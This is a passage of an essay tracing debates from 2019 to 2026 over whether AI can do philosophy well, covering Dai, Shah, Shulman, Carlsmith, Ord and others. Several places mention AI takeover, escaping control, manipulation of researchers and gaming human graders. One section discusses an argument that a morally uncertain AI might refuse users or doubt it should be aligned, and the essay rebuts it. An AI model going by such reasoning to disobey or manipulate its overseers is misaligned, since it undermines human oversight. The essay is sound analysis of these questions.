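Shah agreed that this mattered if engineers trained AI directly to make progress in each subject. But he expected there would be too little data for that, and that engineers would need an indirect method, such as having AI build on human reasoning, as in Christiano's iterated amplification. With such a method, the lack of a check might make metaphilosophy hard to solve but not make AI favour technology over philosophy. He thought the larger number of scientific papers only continued the existing imbalance, in which people put more effort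 into technology than into philosophy.

Language models now write philosophical arguments easily, as Shah's point about the amount of text on the internet would suggest. But more text mainly helps an AI imitate philosophers. Dai was asking whether anyone could tell when the AI's arguments were wrong, and on that question Dai seems to have had the better case.

### What remained in dispute

In a separate branch of the thread, Shah asked how much of the problem came from AI. He thought the underlying problem was that people judge badly in unfamiliar conditions, especially on moral questions, and that progress keeps creating such conditions. Dai agreed that this made sense. He thought moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up without AI, but he would still be quite concerned. He added that some philosophical problems are specific to AI or to particular plans for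 aligning it, such as what corrigibility means in Christiano's plan.

Dai also granted that AI might acquire philosophical ability without anyone understanding how, since humans had, but he thought relying on this was risky. If human-level AI arrived without the ability, people would have no plan, and if it seemed to have the ability, they would not know whether to trust it. Shah said that people's poor understanding of their own philosophical ability was a strong argument for Dai's position.

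Shah had already removed his optimism about corrigible AI from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it. One possible argument was that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had damaged people's values. But he saw a flaw in this argument, because if earlier generations' values had been corrupted, their descendants would not see the change as corruption.

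The opinion Shah published later that month still leaned towards his original view. He thought people who built useful AI might naturally solve the philosophical problems before they did anything too extreme or their values were irreversibly corrupted, but he was very uncertain and wanted more people to think about the problem. Dai did not oppose work on corrigibility, but had objected that such a strong statement in its favour might discourage people from looking into the other routes. Each thought the other's choice of work was reasonable given the other's beliefs, though Shah said he would not make Dai's choice himself.

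## Deferring to language models, 2023 to 2026

When Shah and Dai argued in February 2019, OpenAI had just announced GPT-2, a language model whose writing often became incoherent within a page. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 could write a passable essay on whether copied minds matter morally. People who wanted to leave philosophy to AI could now point to a machine that could follow a philosophical argument, and Dai had to explain what it still lacked.

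### "Maximize ethical goodness"

One of the first arguments to use a real model as evidence was a reply to Dai's 2023 post on metaphilosophy. *Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that takes one instruction from one user and then tries forever to carry it out as the user intended. The user, who runs a leading AI company, tells the AI to "maximize ethical goodness".

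Dai would worry that the user has no sound theory of ethics, so the AI may settle on a bad one. The writer replies that people intend more than they can spell out. If asked, the user would agree that "ethical goodness" might include things they had never thought of, but would deny that it included special favours for their friends or that its meaning would change if power later corrupted them. An AI that follows the user's intention has to respect all these answers, so it will avoid anything the user would find clearly wrong. The writer thinks that even GPT-4 could describe the kind of world most people intend to live in, without cancer or poverty, and that a superintelligence able to work on its own philosophical skills would hardly do worse.

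On this view, the main remaining risk is that the person in charge has different ethics from one's own. The post also includes a danger credited to Dai, that weaker AI might drive people crazy before the aligned superintelligence arrives. For example, if Coca-Cola's advertising persuaded the user to sincerely want to fill the universe with Coca-Cola, the superintelligence would do it.

The argument works for clear cases, but an intention may not settle the unclear ones. If the same executive were asked whether simulated people count, they might say "whatever turns out to be right", which leaves the AI with the same question and no method for answering it. The post also assumes the user already accepts something like coherent extrapolated volition, so it relies on a proposal with its own unsolved problems.

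### Shulman's hope

Carl Shulman, who has long studied the consequences of advanced AI, had a more specific reason for optimism. On a podcast in 2023, he explained how people might keep AI under control, for example by reading its thoughts and training it on inputs designed to expose bad behaviour. Dai objected that this would leave weak and fragile humans in charge of a powerful civilisation. He thought Shulman's methods would mostly replace the risk of obvious disasters, such as an AI takeover, with the risk of less obvious ones, in which people go crazy or never arrive at the right values.

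Shulman replied that science and prediction markets already correct mistakes, though imperfectly. With aligned AI, people could run similar processes much more cheaply and on every kind of question, including philosophy. They could cross-examine AI systems, check their answers for consistency and score their forecasts. He saw such methods as an important part of supervising AI and expected them, if they worked, to bring opinions much closer together.

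Dai said he had not seen enough detail to judge the idea, and repeated his doubt that the same methods would suit science and philosophy. Another participant asked whether the same people tend to be good at both, since Dai was good at philosophy, programming and cryptography, and suggested that both might just take intelligence and careful thinking. Dai answered that cryptographers need plenty of each to survive in their field, yet most of them did not seem to be particularly good philosophers. He guessed that they lacked good philosophical intuitions, starting with the intuition that philosophy is important, but he couldn't break the idea down further.

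This is weak evidence, because most cryptographers have never seriously tried to do philosophy. Shulman's list has a more definite gap. Scoring a forecast requires an outcome, and consistency checks catch only views that conflict with one another, so someone who consistently believes that simulated people cannot suffer will pass them.

### Six-fingered hands

Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compared philosophy to a well-known weakness of image generators. He had been playing with Stable Diffusion, which made beautiful landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers. He listed several proposed explanations. Hands can take many poses, are usually partly hidden in photographs, and are tiny in most training images. Developers also hadn't collected enough good pictures of them.

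Dai expected them to solve this problem eventually. Anyone can recognise a bad hand at a glance, anatomists understand how hands work, and developers can always take more photographs. Philosophy has many of the same difficulties, including a shortage of good examples and much unhelpful text labelled "philosophy". But nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or easily tell whether an AI is getting better at it, and the field has no equivalent of anatomy to consult.

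One commenter suspected that the landscapes were just as bad as the hands, and that people notice mistakes in hands more. Dai replied that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would draw such deformed hands. But if the commenter was right, the comparison is even more worrying, because an AI's philosophical mistakes might be like those in the landscapes, which almost nobody notices.

Another reader distinguished two problems that the post had treated as one. Good examples of hands exist and people agree on which they are, so someone only has to collect them, but people may not agree on what a good example of philosophy is. Dai was unsure which problem philosophy has and gave some weight to each.

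In a later note, Dai reported that image generators had become much better at drawing hands, but that the leading models of the time still could not count the fingers in a picture. Three of them said that an image with eight fingers had ten, and a fourth said twelve.

### Is philosophy a special case?

A critic of the comparison asked why Dai singled out philosophy. Developers often train AI by rewarding answers that people approve of, which can teach it to produce bad answers that look good. An AI might propose an economic policy that wins approval and then ruins the country. Bad philosophy that looks good is another case of this, so the critic thought researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding honest and competent behaviour. The critic also expected people to notice if AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician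 that was bad at mathematics.

Dai answered that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He was more worried about mistakes that people could not undo, such as believers locking in their present values to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology. He also expected developers to make AI very persuasive, and people might then not notice its bad arguments. He was uncertain about many of the critic's other questions, and he thought this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk.

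The critic was probably right that a general solution would help. If researchers could reliably reward AI for being right instead of for seeming right, they could presumably use the same method in philosophy. But they would have to test the method on questions whose answers they knew, and success there might not carry over to philosophy.

Another commenter thought people didn't need to work out any of this in advance. Advanced AI could explore philosophy if it had a reason to, so people would eventually get "industrial production of high quality philosophy" as long as the AI did not take away their influence over the future.

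### An assistant with no philosophy of its own

In November 2025 a philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time gave Dai a more detailed case for waiting. The philosopher agreed that the questions were important but thought they added little to the difficulty of alignment. In the philosopher's view, developers should, and probably would, build corrigible assistants instead of AI systems that try to impose their own philosophical views on the world. People could then use the assistants to answer the questions. Shah had hoped for much the same in 2019.

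Dai asked what the optimism was based on. The philosopher imagined asking an AI about some problem and getting a complete map of it. The map would list every possible view and explain why no others were possible. It would give the most serious objections to each view, the replies to them, the objections to those replies, and so on. Human philosophers can spend their whole lives on a small corner of such a map, and because they make mistakes, their successors cannot fully trust even that corner.

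Dai replied that the map could be very large. If each argument has five serious replies, each of those has five more, and so on, the tenth layer alone would contain almost ten million arguments. Somebody who read one a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 81 years to read them all. A good philosopher would skip most of them, but deciding which to skip takes the judgement that people are unsure AI has. No one knows how many layers a given problem needs, either. Dai also pointed out that philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what follows from it.

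He expected many people to give up and let AI draw the conclusions, especially if AI was also speeding up technology and creating urgent new questions. He therefore thought the transition to advanced AI would be enormously risky unless people either solved metaphilosophy or built AI that could reach correct conclusions by itself.

Such a map would still be useful. It could expose invalid steps and unanswered objections, which might settle some disputes. For the rest, it would give people a much better description of their disagreement.

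It may also be hard to keep philosophy out of the assistant. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that no theory of metaethics has conclusive arguments behind it, so a good alignment researcher, human or AI, should be uncertain about the nature of values. Many plausible theories are incompatible with complete alignment to what people want. For example, if some moral truths bind every rational being, an AI might have to refuse a user who wanted something wrong. An AI that takes these theories seriously can't be sure that it ought to be fully aligned. This is a real tension, but uncertainty need not lead to disobedience. A civil servant can doubt that the law is always right and still follow it, and an assistant might do the same.

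### Handing decisions over

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, argued in an interview with Forethought that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, and that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe. They also discussed elected AI representatives and whether people should be able to take back control afterwards. Adelstein leaned towards telling AI to do what is objectively good instead of what humans would want on reflection, though he expected both to lead to the same outcome eventually.

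Deferring to language models depends on AI being good at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog gave perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they could not, he thought AI would probably get closer to the right answers than humans would.

He gave several reasons. Philosophers mostly don't need experiments, so AI could work through philosophical problems quickly. People also know many things they cannot directly verify, such as that stars still exist after they leave the visible universe, and whatever allows people to know these things can plausibly be copied. Evolution produced this ability while selecting for reproduction, so engineers who aim directly at philosophical competence should be able to do better. Finally, a world full of superintelligent AI would have a huge amount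 of labour for inventing better methods.

The comparison with evolution is the strongest of these, and Dai conceded in 2010 that human philosophical ability might be a side effect. But engineers must be able to recognise philosophical competence before they can aim for it.

Bentham's Bulldog proposed an "escalating ladder" for making AI better at philosophy. People can often recognise philosophy that is better than what they could write themselves, so human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for unwelcome conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce AI slightly better at philosophy than the graders. This AI would grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could also train several separate lines of AI and trust the conclusions that those lines agreed on.

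Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. Small errors could add up. To use an invented number, if each generation kept 98% of the previous generation's sound standards and never recovered the rest, only about 67% would be left after 20 generations. Later generations might instead notice and repair the earlier mistakes, as people sometimes do, but the first human graders could not tell which was happening.

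He considered another proposal, arguably the most promising, which he called the "Carl plan" after Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then give the system that did best the questions whose answers can't be checked.

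This turns Shulman's 2023 hope into something people could try, but it has the weakness Dai had suspected. One reader of Forethought's newsletter sympathized with the objection that good reasoning about verifiable questions may differ from good reasoning about unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog had raised this objection himself and answered that if the best reasoners in every other field could not do philosophy reliably, it was hard to see what could give people more assurance.

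Even if this is the best available method, it may not be good enough. Two of the AI systems might do equally well on every test and then disagree about whether people should replace themselves with simulations, and their scores would not show which one to trust. If one system clearly scored highest, that might be because of skills unrelated to ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admitted that an AI might also need the right moral intuitions to start from. He hoped that superintelligence would at least lack some common human biases, such as the failure to grasp very large numbers.

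### What language models have shown so far

In 2016 Dai forecast that finding proofs would be among the first activities to benefit from AI, and moral philosophy among the last. The prediction about proofs has held up very well, since AI proved major mathematical conjectures in 2026 and no comparable breakthrough in moral philosophy has followed. Dai's reason was that AI would do best at what people can describe precisely. That has held up less well, because language models could write competent essays on ethics years before they could prove those conjectures. The prediction about moral philosophy is harder to check because there is no agreed way to grade the answers.

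Most of the evidence about how well language models do philosophy comes from people's impressions. Bentham's Bulldog judged that the models of 2026 answered philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students or professional philosophers. An earlier forum writer thought AI would probably be especially bad at philosophy in the years before superintelligence. The writer saw a hint of this in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-form writing.

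Some academics already use AI in their research. Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) describes a year of social media discussion about colleagues who had embraced AI, and notes that many sympathisers still felt a need to make excuses. Their interest suggests that AI can be useful to philosophers, but it is weak evidence about whether AI reaches the right conclusions, since a tool that finds objections or tidies prose could be popular without being able to judge an argument.

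How good AI already is at philosophy also depends on what philosophy is for. One commenter pointed out that if Ludwig Wittgenstein was right, philosophers should clarify and criticise language instead of building general theories. Language models are good at this, and companies have strong reasons to keep improving them, so AI may be close to the best human level. In 2023 another commenter had told Dai that philosophy is mainly a way of telling coherent stories that give people shared meaning, and that AI was already very good at this in many cases. On this view, the quality of a philosophical text depends on its coherence, its fit with science and other texts, and how people respond to it.

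Dai replied that before the invention of logic, someone could have said the same about mathematics, that a proof is good only because people find it convincing. Logic later supplied a better standard. He did not know whether philosophy would ever get one, but he could not rule it out. He also thought the commenter's view undermined itself, because if no philosophical claim is true or false, the commenter's claim isn't true either.

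### Carlsmith and human-like philosophy

In January 2026 Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, tried to say how much philosophy AI alignment requires. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats philosophy as the way people extend familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. Dai had described it similarly in 2019. A philosopher compares a general principle with intuitions about particular cases and adjusts both until they fit, which is called reflective equilibrium. AI will have to extend ideas such as honesty to situations no human has faced, and people will want it to do so in ways they would approve of.

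Carlsmith wrote "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no single correct way to do philosophy. For example, two people might start with the same moral practices and reach different conclusions about medical experiments on pigs, without either making a mistake. If so, teaching an AI philosophy may be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it physics. Other people might prefer a different culture, and Carlsmith took no stand on which humans an AI should resemble.

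He divided the problem into capability and disposition. The AI must be able to do philosophy as people would on reflection, and it must actually do it that way. He expected sufficiently advanced AI to become capable by default, since a superintelligence would know how humans extend their ideas better than humans do, but he thought getting it to use that knowledge would be harder. He also thought the timing of this capability might matter, because people would rely on weaker systems before they had a superintelligence.

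Carlsmith rejected the stronger claim that people must solve philosophy, or even choose a method for solving it, before they build powerful AI. He said they need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, and that humanity has always been in this situation. In his view, an AI that only avoids lying, without trying to be as honest as possible, does not need a perfect concept of honesty, and it takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that killing everyone or escaping human control is bad. He added that people make philosophical mistakes all the time and survive, and that many borderline cases matter less because they are borderline.

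His main exception was manipulation. People probably care a great deal about the difference between persuasion and manipulation, but they cannot say exactly what it is. A very capable AI will face this question constantly, because it will be able to predict how a person will react to almost anything it says. It may know that the person will answer yes if it explains a choice one way and no if it explains it another way. Asking which explanation they prefer does not help, because the AI has to choose how to word that question too. In other cases, the situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time.

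Carlsmith wanted people to first build AI that does not go rogue, and then use it to work out how to make later AI do philosophy in a more human-like way. This is a careful form of deferral, and it could work for questions such as how to settle space. He acknowledged that it works less well for manipulation, because the AI helping with this research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers.

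He also explained why it might be harder to train AI in philosophy than in other subjects that lack quick feedback. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the next decade, but developers can grade an AI on forecasts about last year. In ethics, they can find out whether people came to agree on a view, but not whether the view is right. He still thought researchers could make real progress now. They could collect examples of people reasoning well about live problems, have the best human philosophers grade AI, and study how AI changes its views when it can reflect. They could also inspect its reasoning and use *scalable oversight*, techniques for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

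In a comment on the essay, Dai welcomed the attention to the subject but thought Carlsmith had understated the difficulties. Human examples and grades are slow and expensive to produce, and nobody has an ultimate standard to check them against. Human graders may also become unreliable once a superhuman AI searches for whatever wins their approval. Dai found the published results of scalable oversight underwhelming so far and expected philosophy to be unusually hard for it. An AI might also seem competent while lacking some important part of human philosophical ability.

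Dai added a problem that he had not yet written about at length. Philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong, even within a single tradition. The builders of a human-like AI would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce all of humanity's traditions, perhaps with some compromise between them. Dai found neither option acceptable. Carlsmith had compared this choice to the familiar question of whose wishes an AI should follow, but the comparison does not make the choice easier.

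Dai's biggest fear was that AI might surpass humans at most things while still being bad at philosophy, and that people would find this out when it might already be impossible to stop. He later saw one narrow way out, if the AI systems realised they were bad at philosophy and understood what this implied. He expected them to lack this strategic competence too, though that might be somewhat easier to fix. The essay alarmed another reader for a simpler reason, that people are already in an absurdly dangerous situation if they have to rely on an AI's concept of manipulation to protect them.

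### The long reflection and the long self-correction

By 2026 Dai was arguing openly for delay. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he criticised early AI safety researchers for not stressing that people might be unable to solve alignment in time without a long pause. He thought several dangers other than an AI takeover probably called for a pause of decades. For example, people might need to understand consciousness before they could treat AI systems well.

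The best-known proposal for using such a delay is the long reflection, a period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He wanted humanity to reach "existential security" first, by reducing the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keeping it there.

In July 2026, Dai offered a different name and diagnosis in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He objected that the term "AI pause" leaves out the purpose of the pause, and that "long reflection" implies people have only lacked time to think. He thought people were too flawed to build powerful AI safely, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. He therefore ruled out building superintelligence first and asking it for help, even if it were aligned and sincerely wanted to help.

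Dai's list of flaws begins with the lack of a workable moral theory and people's poor record at philosophy and long-term strategy. He thought people also fail to notice how bad they are at both, and gave the examples of early MIRI and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its founder had promised to spend his fortune on doing good. People also want status and power, which not everyone can have, and they often treat morality as a contest for status in which careful thought earns little credit. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophies can mislead them. Dai chose these flaws because they seemed hard to fix even with help from AI or greater human intelligence.

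Some readers disputed the list. One thought FTX was a case of fraud and bad incentives and had little to do with philosophy. He or she also argued that status is what motivates most people to do anything, so trying to remove it might do more harm than good. The reader's main complaint was that Dai had mentioned humanity's inability to cooperate on a large scale only in passing, although any long self-correction would require such cooperation. That seems right, because a world that cannot agree to pause will not have time to fix anything else.

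Dai was hopeful because people have somehow seemed to make progress on these flaws over a very long time. He wanted to protect the conditions that allowed this until people could justify reshaping the universe. A commenter thought the progress had ordinary causes. Machines made it cheaper to do without slaves, and cameras gave public figures a reason to behave well. Most people still pay for cruelty to animals while saying that they oppose it. If moral progress comes from changes like the spread of machines and cameras, waiting will not necessarily produce more of it.

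One reader doubted that even a reflection process people endorse would lead them to their true values, because the order in which they read history and philosophy might change their conclusions. This reader preferred to proceed gradually, starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. Someone else replied that people have no complete set of values to discover and partly make up their values as they meet new situations. Another reader asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, and Dai's post did not include a test for this.

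Ord replied that he strongly agreed with Dai and saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. The self-correction describes how people would have to change during a long reflection, which also includes learning what science makes possible. He was not fully convinced that humans are bad at philosophy, or even sure how to make that claim meaningful. He too pointed to the past three thousand years, when humanity made great progress even though very few people had the freedom to think about these questions. Ideally, he would give the process thousands of years. He had calculated that it could last up to millions of years before humanity lost an appreciable fraction of the future to the delay.

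Dai asked whether Ord had meant the reflection to come before or after superintelligence. Ord said before, and thought that MacAskill had meant the same. He said people could use narrower and safer tools in the meantime, such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. He wanted to hold back only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had shown that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version.

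They still disagreed about which step comes first. If by 2100 the world had got rid of its nuclear weapons, learned to stop engineered viruses and agreed not to build superintelligence, Ord would say that humanity had dealt with the urgent dangers and could take its time to think. Dai would say that it was not yet secure, because the people keeping the agreement would still have most of the flaws on his list. They might drift irreversibly towards the wrong values, or become overconfident and end the process early. Dai therefore thought humanity could secure itself only once the self-correction was largely complete.

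Ord accepted that there might be such traps but expected them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also wanted to avoid giving the process a formal structure because that might make it easier to get stuck. His historical evidence comes from a world of many separate societies, where one could go badly wrong without the rest doing so too. A world united enough to enforce a ban on superintelligence might have lost some of that protection. Ord granted that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards was a simplification. Some self-correction probably has to come first, since people as overconfident as Dai describes would be unlikely to agree to the pause.

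## Why few people took up the problem

By 2026 people had been arguing about AI and philosophy for more than two decades, yet hardly anyone had made the problem their main work. Participants have offered many explanations. Some, if true, would mean there is less to worry about. Others, such as an off-putting name, have no bearing on whether Dai is right.

### How marginal it was

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai asked why almost nobody else was interested in metaphilosophy, even as other areas of AI safety attracted more money and talent. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned it.

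*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) tried to index every line of research its compilers had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. It put OpenAI's Superalignment team at about 30 full-time staff and DeepMind's alignment team at about 40, but it also gave separate entries to projects with a single researcher, one of which had a budget of $33,200. The review and its appendices both link to Dai's post, but the post describes one person who was not making much progress alone.

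For the survey's 2025 edition, Arb Research went through a year of alignment papers and every post on the AI Alignment Forum. It roughly estimated that more than 500 people worked on improving models by adjusting their outputs. Arb acknowledged that the survey mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), also sorts research by problem and counts 24 lines of work on the difficulty of specifying human values. That problem is related to metaphilosophy, but someone could learn to specify people's values perfectly and still not know whether those values were good.

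Surveys like these miss people who think about a question without publishing, but Dai had also seen few people take up the problem. He told Will Aldred, a forum contributor who found his case persuasive, that he could not recall a professional philosopher ever saying publicly that AI might be relatively bad at philosophy. Readers usually upvoted his posts, but few wrote comments in support, so he could not tell who agreed with him.

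Interest has grown since then. In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. In 2026 LessWrong's moderators curated one of Dai's posts, recommending it to the whole site. Forethought interviewed him that year and published the essay by Bentham's Bulldog on whether AI can do philosophy. So far this interest has produced more discussion than research.

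### Reasons to think there is less to worry about

Dai's 2023 post describes the positions of four unnamed people he knew. Person A expected the first human-level AI to have a big lead over its rivals. Person A thought that this AI, if aligned, could soon copy human minds into computers, and that those copies could answer the philosophical questions. Person B thought it would not be very hard to make AI good at philosophy and had an idea how, but was too busy to publish it. Person C kept metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working on other things. Person D agreed that the problem was important and too neglected, but thought they could contribute more to intent alignment.

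Only A and B gave a reason to doubt the concern. A's plan requires a large lead, successful alignment, fast progress in copying brains, and copies that are good at philosophy. Nobody can assess B's idea without seeing it, and one reader asked Dai to obtain a written version, even if it was only "a pile of crappy notes-to-self". C and D did not disagree with Dai but worked on something else.

The most important explanation is deferral. Christiano and Shah argued that people can safely leave the questions until they have helpful AI, and if they were right, neglecting the questions now is reasonable. Several people who thought carefully about the problem gave this as their reason for working on other things. But most AI researchers have never said what they think of the problem, and their silence is poor evidence that they considered the case for working on it and rejected it.

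Some people doubted there is any right way to do philosophy. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, raised this doubt in the first reply to Dai's post. He still thought some philosophy is better than other philosophy, just as some methods of training neural networks are better than others even though none is best for every network. He wanted philosophy that was better at solving the problems he cared about.

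Another commenter gave a reason the problem might remain despite this doubt. Many people in AI safety believe that a powerful mind can have almost any goals, so its builders have to take special care to give it the ones they want. Its starting probabilities for hypotheses and its way of making decisions may vary just as widely. If so, "good philosophy" partly means philosophy done as people would want it done, and an AI will not do it that way unless someone designs it to.

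Leahy also doubted that metaphilosophy had much to do with the worst futures, those with enormous amounts of suffering. He blamed the urge to maximise whatever one thinks is good, and expected ordinary, decent humanist values to prevent most of the danger. Such values would probably rule out a great deal of deliberate cruelty, but they are less help with simulated people, because decent humanists disagree about whether a simulation can suffer.

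### More urgent risks

Leahy's main practical reason was lack of time. He expected everyone to die unless people made very rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and he put metaphilosophy among the problems that are "important, but not (as) urgent". He said he wished the lack of a finished theory of probability or choice were what held people back, but that the real world was very far from that.

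The argument from urgency is that people have to survive before they can do any more philosophy. It works only if they can put philosophy off until after they have prevented an AI takeover. Otherwise, a short deadline for preventing a takeover is also a short deadline for philosophy. Urgency also cannot explain why almost nobody worked on the problem, since a field with hundreds of researchers could have spared two or three.

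Leahy wanted more time to work on both problems, for example through legal limits on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Dai asked what would happen if campaigners won a pause by warning about AI takeover and researchers then solved alignment, or seemed to. The pause would end, and the sooner the researchers succeeded, the less time would be left for everything else. Leahy agreed that a pause was not a full solution, but thought it would still gain a useful amount of time.

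### No feedback and no obvious projects

Leahy also thought that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without outside correction. He had seen clever young people become absorbed in philosophy until their funding ran out. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about the foundations of reality, and he thought people who want to understand philosophy should do something comparable, such as founding an institution or persuading strangers. He expected to learn more from building his company than from thinking hard in isolation.

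Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had ever done it successfully. Leahy answered that acting in the world had made him less confused about many things, including his own values, but he did not name a philosophical problem that anyone had solved this way. Running a company may well teach a founder how people behave under pressure, but it is hard to see how it would show anyone whether a simulated person is conscious.

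Another participant suggested that good philosophers borrow methods from activities that do provide feedback. One example was the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee the bettor a loss. It comes from real gambling, and philosophers now use it to argue about what makes beliefs rational. Another was Socrates' comparison of virtue with health and strength, which his listeners understood better. On this account, philosophy becomes riskier the further it goes beyond what people have tested.

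If that is right, it explains why practical people avoided the subject, but it also supports Dai's claim that people answer these questions unreliably.

A commenter called Domenic thought more people would join Dai if he had progress to show. Domenic wrote that the founder of a new field has to show that its problems are tractable as well as interesting. MIRI's theoretical research had attracted a small community because it produced papers and posts slowly but steadily. The large AI companies offered good salaries, conferences and work that improved real products. Dai had not offered a community or a research programme that others could join.

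Aldred likewise told Dai that he could not imagine anyone moving into the area when it had no list of smaller problems to start on and no mentors in the training programmes for new researchers. Money and status also drew promising people towards experiments on intent alignment.

Abstract work could still attract people, however. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and what it means for them to be aligned, had about two full-time researchers in 2023 and several funders. Kosoy told Dai that such a theory was a better starting point than metaphilosophy because researchers could use it to model agents that reason about philosophical questions. She also doubted that "philosophy" was a natural category with a theory of its own. Her programme can at least produce theorems, which lets others see when it has made progress.

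Dai did suggest some smaller projects. Researchers could check whether a plan for aligning AI would still turn out acceptably under each of the main views about what morality is. They could also train a language model to reason better about philosophy and see how much it improved. A more unusual idea was to train a copy of a model purely to persuade people, then subtract the resulting changes in its internal numbers from the original. Dai hoped this might produce a model that relied less on tricks. But sound arguments also persuade people, so the subtraction might remove some of the model's good reasoning too.

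An ordinary research group could have taken on these projects, so there was some work to do. But Dai was wary of partial success. He thought almost nobody yet trusted AI with philosophy because it was so plainly bad at it. If AI came to seem much better at philosophy than it was, he thought, many people would start to trust it and could be hard to dissuade.

### An attempt to define success

Thane Ruthenis, who won a prize in the AI Impacts competition, thought the main obstacle to expanding and automating philosophy was the lack of robust definitions. He thought that with such definitions, people could tell whether a piece of philosophy had succeeded, and funding would follow.

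Ruthenis's own definition, in which philosophers break reality down into separate fields, includes a test of whether they have done it well. Someone who knows nothing about a spinning gear can learn a lot about one fragment of it by examining another, because all the fragments turn together and are made of the same metal. Once they know the gear's speed and material, they learn almost nothing more about the first fragment by examining the second. Speed and material are good concepts for the gear because they capture what its parts share.

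The definition gives a way to reject concepts that change to suit each example, because they have not captured what the examples share. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Wood gets lighter when it burns, but metals get heavier, so phlogiston needed positive weight in one case and negative weight in the other.

This is a real test that a funder could understand, but it works best where there are observations to organise. Two people can divide up the facts about simulated minds in the same way and still disagree about whether to create such minds. Ruthenis's proposal might make part of philosophy easier to fund without addressing the questions Dai considers most dangerous.

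### The 2026 dispute over scope

In 2026 a critic argued on LessWrong that Dai had made the problem too general to work on. The critic accepted some metaphilosophy but wanted a far narrower goal than solving every problem or finding "a perfect ground truth for everything". Otherwise, the critic warned, people might never solve the problem and then use that failure to justify very costly policies, such as an AI pause, without showing why a solution was necessary. The critic thought that philosophy and politics together could probably secure 80 to 90% of the future's value much more easily than all of it. The critic expected some moral disagreements to persist, and expected that enough people would always want more resources that trade could not fully satisfy everyone.

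A defender of Dai replied that the field should spread its effort over several approaches, and asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. On this view, metaphilosophy matters because people may be judging their existing plans by badly mistaken standards. Someone who narrows the question too early will probably use those same standards to decide which part to keep.

The critic has a good case about how to organise research, since solving philosophy is too broad a task for anyone to start on directly. But the figure of 80 to 90% depends on people already knowing roughly what is valuable. If they are wrong about which beings are conscious, they could trade fairly with one another and still lose most of what matters. The defender's request was also very modest, and the critic's argument gives little reason to refuse it.

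The critic and the defender disagreed about whether anyone was already working on the problem. The critic thought Forethought was, under the name "AI macrostrategy", but the defender did not think this was what Dai meant by metaphilosophy.

### The word "metaphilosophy"

The defender also disliked the word "metaphilosophy". Many people have a low opinion of philosophy, and the word can lead them to think the same of a project meant to be different. Plato and Kant were doing metaphilosophy too, so the name doesn't distinguish the project from earlier work. The defender added that many readers think of "guy who uses the word metaphilosophy" as a type of person to avoid.

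Leahy made a related complaint in 2023. He thought the concept was so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will arrive at it, and that such broad categories are usually a sign of confusion. He also saw drawbacks to raising the subject outside the forums, writing that a politician worried about jobs will not want to hear about the reasoning of future superintelligences. Dai asked whether the subject was really that weird, and whether talking about it had ever backfired on him. Leahy insisted that it was weird, although he admitted exaggerating his example for comic effect.

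The name probably did put some people off. But Dai often wrote about "AI philosophical competence" instead, a much plainer term, and in November 2025 he described that subject as largely neglected too. The defender's suggestions included "rigorous epistemology" and "agent foundations". The second would be misleading, because it is already the name of MIRI's theoretical research, which Dai had distinguished from metaphilosophy in 2018.

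Mitchell Porter, another participant in the 2023 thread, thought that Dai's question would occur only to people who already believed three things: that superhuman AI is coming, that its design will decide whether the outcome is good, and that the first such systems will set the rules for everything afterwards. Few people had ever held all three beliefs. Those who did often looked down on academic philosophy, so they might study the abilities philosophy requires under other names, such as "metacognition" or "concept formation".

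### Few philosophers in alignment

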